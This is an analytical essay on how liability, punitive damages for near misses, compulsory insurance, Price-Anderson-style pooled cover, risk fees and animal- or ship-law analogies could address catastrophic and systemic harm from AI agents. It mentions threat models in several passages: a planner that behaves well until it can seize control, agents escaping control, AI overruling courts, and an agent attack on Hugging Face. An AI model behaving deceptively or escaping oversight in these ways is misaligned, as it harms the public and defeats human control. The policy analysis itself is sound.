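Liability works better than regulation if the firm knows more than the regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with harms that have occurred, while regulators have to check everybody. But liability works badly if the harm could exceed what the firm owns, since the firm has no financial reason to worry about losses it can't pay. It also works badly if the firm is likely to escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly over many victims, appears only after years, or is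 hard to trace.

Liability is poorly suited to an existential harm from planning agents, because the developer responsible is unlikely to be able to pay for the harm or to be sued for it. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which usually favours liability. But this advantage may disappear for a systemic effect, since no firm sees the whole pattern and an authority with figures from all of them might. Shavell concluded that societies should often use both liability and regulation, as they do for fires and pollution.

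### A firm that can't pay

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion wants to release an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than the $50 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, or 1/200 of the total.

Suppose that a safety measure would remove the danger completely and cost $1 billion. Society would benefit, because the measure would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion. But the firm would be spending $1 billion to save an expected $50 million, and shareholders who cared only about money would object. Even if the firm were worth $1 trillion, its expected loss would be $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

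Krook proposes making developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. This would make lawsuits against the firm easier to win, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the firm would still have only $50 billion to lose.

If the harm is human extinction, the expected damages fall to zero, because nobody can sue and nobody can pay. The firm's directors would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but their own lives and those of the people they care about are a tiny part of what is at stake. They may also believe that the chance of extinction is much lower than 1 in 1,000. A permanent loss of control would leave people alive, but a court wouldn't be much use to them if AI systems could overrule it.

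### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to make AI developers pay before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that developers pay punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, when their systems cause a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. American courts normally require malicious or reckless behaviour for such damages, but Weil would not. The amount would reflect how much risk of an uninsurable catastrophe the developer took when it released the system.

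In the invented example, suppose the agent also has a 1 in 2 chance of causing $100 million of harm through the same fault. A court that awarded $20 billion on top of the compensation would bring the firm's expected payment up to the full $10 billion. But if the chance of the smaller harm were only 1 in 10, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the firm is worth. With these figures, the scheme works in full only if that chance is at least 1 in 5.

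The proposal also faces legal obstacles. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $20 billion is 200 times $100 million. A court would also need an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can produce a reliable one. Still, the proposal would make small incidents expensive before a larger one occurs. If a court had treated the July attack on Hugging Face as a near miss, other developers would have had a strong financial reason to check their own agents.

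Weil's proposal would not help against a planner that behaves perfectly until it can take control, because such a planner would never cause the smaller harm. It also does little about slow effects with many contributors. The parts shortage might first idle a factory for a day, and the factory's owner would have 10,000 firms to sue, none of which took an unreasonable risk. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no smaller harm to sue over. Replacing workers with cheaper software is usually legal, and wages might even be rising at the time.

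### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that a driver without savings can still pay for an injury they cause. A similar rule for AI companies would increase the money available to victims. It could also lead insurers to watch the agents, since they would have a reason to prevent accidents they have to pay for. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, sent engineers to inspect its customers' boilers. An AI insurer might similarly ask to see a developer's alerts and charge more if the developer's staff kept ignoring them.

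Insurance wouldn't close the gap in the worked example. If the law required the firm to buy another $100 billion of cover, a fair premium for the 1 in 1,000 risk would be $100 million. Adding the $50 million the firm already stands to lose brings the total to $150 million, which is still about 67 times too little. In addition, a premium makes the firm more careful only if it falls when the firm reduces its risk, and an insurer can't calculate a discount for a risk it can't measure.

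At a panel in October 2026, legal and technology experts discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that they raised two difficulties. The technology changes too quickly for insurers to price its risks easily, and different companies' systems may share similar weaknesses. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms that each have a 1% chance of a large claim in a year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about one claim a year and set money aside. If all 100 firms run on the same faulty model, it may go decades without a claim and then receive 100 at once.

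Liability insurance is a poor fit for slow effects with many contributors because it pays only when somebody is legally responsible. A hospital can instead insure its own losses. If it runs out of syringes, its insurer might pay for the disruption no matter whose agent caused it. Insurers would also see similar claims from many hospitals, which could serve as a warning. But this cover doesn't give the companies behind the agents any reason to change them, and no insurance can compensate people for a permanent loss of control.

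### State-backed cover on the nuclear model

One proposal the October panel discussed would draw on the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk of a nuclear accident. Today each nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors have to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to this total, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation if it isn't enough.

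The shared second layer gives every operator a financial interest in how the others run their plants, because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their safety. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how they accepted this because they feared that one bad plant could ruin the whole industry. AI developers with a common fund might let inspectors compare their logs for the same reason, which would be a step towards cross-developer monitoring.

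Critics have long objected that the limit on liability is a subsidy, because the operators keep the profits while the public bears the largest risks. The amounts are also far too small for an existential harm. A loss of $10 trillion would be more than 600 times the size of the nuclear fund. The government's promise to help afterwards would be worthless for anything close to extinction.

Cristian Trout avoids part of this problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He wants the government to insure AI developers against such risks and charge them a fee based on how dangerous their systems are. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the danger. In the worked example, the fair fee would be $10 billion, payable before release, so the firm would spend $1 billion on the safety measure to avoid it. Because the government collects the fee in advance, the scheme doesn't depend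 on anyone being able to sue after a catastrophe.

The difficulty is estimating the chance of harm. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the fee should be $100 million, and charging $10 billion would stop a useful product for no good reason. Even Carlsmith, a careful writer with no money at stake, doubled his estimate of existential risk within about a year. Developers who have to pay the fee would have strong reason to argue for a low estimate.

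In principle, a fee could work better than a lawsuit against slow effects with many contributors. An authority that saw the parts shortage developing could charge a small fee for every order above a firm's normal needs. All 10,000 firms would then have a reason to order less, and the authority wouldn't have to prove that any of them was at fault. But that fee would tax a problem the authority already knew about. Trout's fee depends on how dangerous each developer's systems are, which is hard to determine if the danger comes from interactions among many companies' agents.

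### Dogs, wolves and ships

The Harvard proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, which is modelled on medieval animal law, also distinguishes AI systems by risk. According to Harvard Magazine, it compares a low-risk system, such as a city's chatbot, to a Pomeranian, and one that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first to a pit bull. The higher-risk system needs closer regulation, but the hospital is still liable for what it does.

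The proposal relies mostly on prevention for wolves, the dangerous systems that have no owner. Regulation would keep wolves away from anything dangerous, and agents would carry digital "dog tags", much like the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose. Weinstock also suggests that the law treat truly autonomous agents somewhat like corporations, and that industry insurance pools or government compensation funds pay their victims.

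*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) takes a similar idea from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. A court could seize its money or shut down its software. This would help the victims of a modest harm, but they could recover only what the agent owned, and a planner that controlled essential infrastructure would be hard to seize or shut down.

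The line between AI agents with owners ("pit bulls") and those without ("wolves") is less clear than the names suggest. Harvard Magazine presents the July attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and stored their messages, so they had an owner, though it wasn't paying enough attention. If an agent became ownerless just by escaping control, a developer could avoid liability through its own carelessness, which is surely the opposite of what the proposal intends.

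The framework is least useful for slow effects with many contributors, because it classifies agents one at a time. It would class each of the 10,000 ordering agents as a Pomeranian, with a known owner and very little power to hurt anybody. Dog tags would help an investigator identify every owner, but a court would still have to decide what each of them had done wrong by ordering five spare parts.
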